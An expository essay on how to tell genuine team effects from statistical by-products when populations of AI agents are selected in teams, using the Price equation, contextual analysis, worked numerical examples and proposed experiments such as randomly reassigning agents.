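A computer model can show what happens at higher levels when the members of a group contribute separately to its success. *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* (Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues, 2024) analyses a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for good solutions by copying and altering candidates. This version arranges the candidates in groups, and groups of groups. At each step it chooses one level at random. If it chooses the lowest level, candidates compete for places inside their own group. If it chooses the next level up, whole groups compete, and copies of the successful groups replace others.

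A group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitness plus a bonus, κ, multiplied by how similar the members are. Warrell and colleagues prove that when κ is zero and there is no mutation, expected average fitness never falls at any level, whichever level reproduces. Copying fitter candidates or fitter groups tends to raise fitness at both levels, so rising team performance is not evidence that a team's members cooperate.

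When κ is large, selection between groups can conflict with selection between individuals. Suppose each group has two candidates, each with fitness 0.6 or 0.4. If uniform groups get the full bonus κ and mixed groups get half of it, a group of two low-fitness candidates scores 0.8 + κ and a mixed group scores 1 + κ/2. The low-fitness group scores higher when κ exceeds 0.4, so copying groups by score can lower the candidates' average fitness.

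Even when κ is zero, group membership affects fitness whenever the algorithm copies whole groups, as in the earlier case of groups copied on their mean trait. So to know whether a team affects its members' fitness, we have to know both what the copying process acts on and whether the members interact. The first is easier to learn for AI populations than for deer, because an engineer who wrote the copying rule can look it up. Warrell and colleagues can split the expected change into one covariance for each level because their program determines which level reproduces at each step.

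In *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level*, Markovitch, Witkowski and Virgo (2018) had to interpret covariances in a simulation without a separate reproductive step for each level. They modelled clusters of fat-like molecules that recruit more molecules from their surroundings. When a cluster reaches 100 molecules, it splits in two, and the program removes another cluster at random. Molecules are the individuals, and a newly recruited molecule counts as the offspring of the one that recruited it. The trait is 1 for molecules whose type belongs to a mixture that keeps recurring in the simulation, and 0 for all others.

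Markovitch and colleagues interpret a positive between-group term as "selection for groups" and conclude that cooperation between molecules favours group selection, but they did not test for a group effect. In their growth formula, the rate at which a molecule recruits others depends on its own type and not on its neighbours. Clusters with many good recruiters would then grow faster for the same reason that herds of fast deer survive better, so at least part of the term could be a by-product of the molecules' individual traits.

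Clusters also matter because one that splits is safe from removal at that moment, so a molecule is better off in a cluster that grows quickly. The averages that Markovitch and colleagues report don't show how much of the between-group term comes from each source. They also caution that they studied a single randomly drawn chemistry and chose the trait knowing which mixture would emerge.

### How by-products would arise in agent teams

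Engineers have good reasons not to assign agents to teams at random, and acting on most of these reasons would enlarge the by-product. For example, if each team runs on its own base model, its members will tend to share that model's strengths. By the formula for sorted groups, if teams have ten members, a correlation of 0.44 between teammates' accuracy is enough to put half of any individual selection on accuracy in the Price equation's between-group term.

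Assigning strong agents together has the same effect. Take nine agents with accuracy scores from 1 to 9, and let fitness rise in a straight line with an agent's own score:

| How the nine agents form three teams | Between-group share |
|---|---|
| By rank: (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6), (7, 8, 9) | 90% |
| At random, on average | 25% |
| Balanced: (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9), (3, 5, 7) | 0% |

*EVOCHAMBER* (2026) assembles a team of three agents for each task. It doesn't simply pick the three best, because strong agents would then accumulate all the experience and weak ones would never take part. If experience improves an agent, sorting agents into teams changes the trait itself, and a single round of data cannot show how much of an agent's ability came from its past teams.

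Contextual analysis can also show a false team effect because of the rule for copying agents. Many programs copy only the best few agents, so fitness jumps at a cut-off instead of rising in a straight line with the score. Suppose that agents with scores of 0, 1 and 2 work in the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and that the program makes two copies of every agent with a score of 2 and deletes the rest. Teammates don't affect an agent's fitness, yet the Price equation attributes 60% of the change to teams and contextual analysis attributes 23%. An analyst who knows the rule can remove the false effect by replacing the score with a variable for being above the cut-off.

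Sometimes agents have no individual scores. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) starts from the common situation in which a team receives one result and someone has to work out which agent was responsible. If the program copies agents according to their team's result, contextual analysis will correctly report a team effect, as it does whenever whole groups are copied. But the scoring rule alone can produce this effect, even among agents that never exchange a message.

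### Noisy scores

Even a correct individual score is usually an estimate from a limited number of test tasks. Suppose users keep or drop agents after long experience, so copying depends on true ability, and each extra unit of ability adds one copy. Each team has ten agents, and teammates do not affect each other. Ability has a variance of 0.5 between teams and 0.5 within them. A researcher has only a short test of each agent, which adds independent random error with a variance of 0.5 to each score.

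Averaging over ten agents cancels most of the error. The team averages contain an error variance of only 0.05, and the other 0.45 is within teams:

| | Between teams | Within teams |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of ability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance of error | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Variance of test score | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Covariance of copies and test score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slope of copies on test score | 0.91 | 0.53 |

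The Price equation attributes 50% of the change to teams, as it would without error, because random error does not covary with the number of copies. The difference between the two slopes gives a β2 of 0.38. Multiplying this by the variance of the team averages, 0.55, gives 0.21 out of a total of 1, so contextual analysis attributes 21% to teams, although the true figure is zero. The team average helps to predict an agent's number of copies only because it contains information about the agent's ability that is missing from the agent's own score.

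Social scientists found the same problem when they measured individual variables badly. Testing each agent on more tasks would reduce it, but testing more agents of the same kind would not. With ten times as many tasks per agent, the error variance falls to 0.05 and the false share to about 4%.

The problem does not arise if the program uses the noisy score itself to choose which agents to copy. Fitness is then a straight-line function of the recorded score, luck included, so both slopes are 1 and β2 is zero. The Price equation attributes 37% to teams, which is the share of the variance in scores that lies between them. The error still matters for the next generation. The number of copies has a covariance of 1.5 with the score but only 1 with ability, and because the copies do not inherit their parents' luck, they would score lower on a fresh test than their parents did. A researcher therefore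 needs to know whether the program used the recorded score to choose agents or the score was a separate measurement.

### Moving agents between teams

AI agents are much easier to experiment on than deer because researchers can put copies of the same variant into several teams at once. The most direct test is to reassign agents to teams at random, keep the tasks and the copying rule the same, and check whether a variant leaves more copies when its teammates have more of the trait.

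Random assignment removes the false team effects that come from curves, unmeasured traits and noisy scores. In the noisy example, the slopes between and within random teams would both be 0.67 on average, and β2 would be zero. The Price equation's between-group share would fall from 50% to about 10%, the usual share for random groups of ten. So a smaller between-group term after reshuffling is not evidence for or against a team effect.

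If a variant leaves more copies among better teammates, team membership affects its fitness under those conditions. This supports a group effect but does not show how it arises. If the program copies agents according to their team's result, this outcome is guaranteed, so an experimenter should also record each agent's own performance. If agents perform better with better teammates, that would suggest that teammates help one another's work. The group effect may still account for only part of the original between-group term. If the relation is linear, multiplying the estimated β2 by the variance of the original team averages gives the size of that part.

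If teammates make no difference, the original between-group term was probably a by-product, at least for the recorded trait. But two team effects could cancel out, as better pasture and stronger competition did in the second explanation for the deer. Detecting them would then require Thies and Watson's method of blocking one pathway. Random reassignment can also break up combinations that worked, for instance by leaving one team with three planners and no tester, so it is safer to exchange only agents with the same role.

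The number of teams matters more than the number of agents. Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run of 20 agents as a single observation because agents with common ancestors resemble one another. Teammates should likewise not be counted as independent observations, so a null result from a few teams does not rule out a substantial effect.

### Running agents alone

When each team consists of identical copies, the experimenter can form mixed teams, or run each variant alone to estimate its counterfactual fitness (how many copies it would leave outside a team). If the variants leave copies in the same proportions alone as in teams, the between-group term is a by-product of individual differences in fitness. If the proportions differ and nothing else differs between the two conditions, something about working in a team changes which variants succeed.

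Computing budgets make this hard to ensure. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares evolved teams of three roles with a single agent, and gives each search about 2,500 calls to the language model. Because a team makes three calls at every step, it completed 64 practice runs while the single agent completed 132. The two therefore differed in how much they practised as well as in structure. Giving the team enough calls to match the single agent's practice would make their budgets unequal.

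A closer control would keep the same agents, tasks and budget per agent, but prevent the agents from exchanging messages and add up their results afterwards. These agents would be a pseudo-group by construction. The control would not work for an agent that only reviews other agents' answers, since it would have nothing to do alone, just as some *Volvox* cells cannot live outside the colony.

Other experiments can measure how teammates affect a result. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message in a team's record with an alternative and let the team continue from there. They can do this exactly when the record contains everything a later agent reads. The average difference in the final result estimates the message's value. They checked the method on six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points. The method measures an agent's contribution to the team's result,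 which matters for selection only if copying depends on that result.

### Selection on teams and teams as agents

A positive result in any of these tests would not show that a team is an individual or an agent in its own right. The groups in Willis and colleagues' simulation form for one game and then dissolve. Selection could favour users who do well in such groups even though no group lasts long enough to leave descendants. A team would be a better candidate for an evolutionary individual if the process copied whole teams and each new team inherited the organisation of the team it was copied from.

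Whether a team is an agent depends on how it makes decisions, for example whether it keeps pursuing the same aim when its members change. The team that Cao and colleagues describe worked towards one goal under a supervisor through more than 100 changes of membership and roles. It might therefore have some claim to be a single agent, even though there was no selection between teams.
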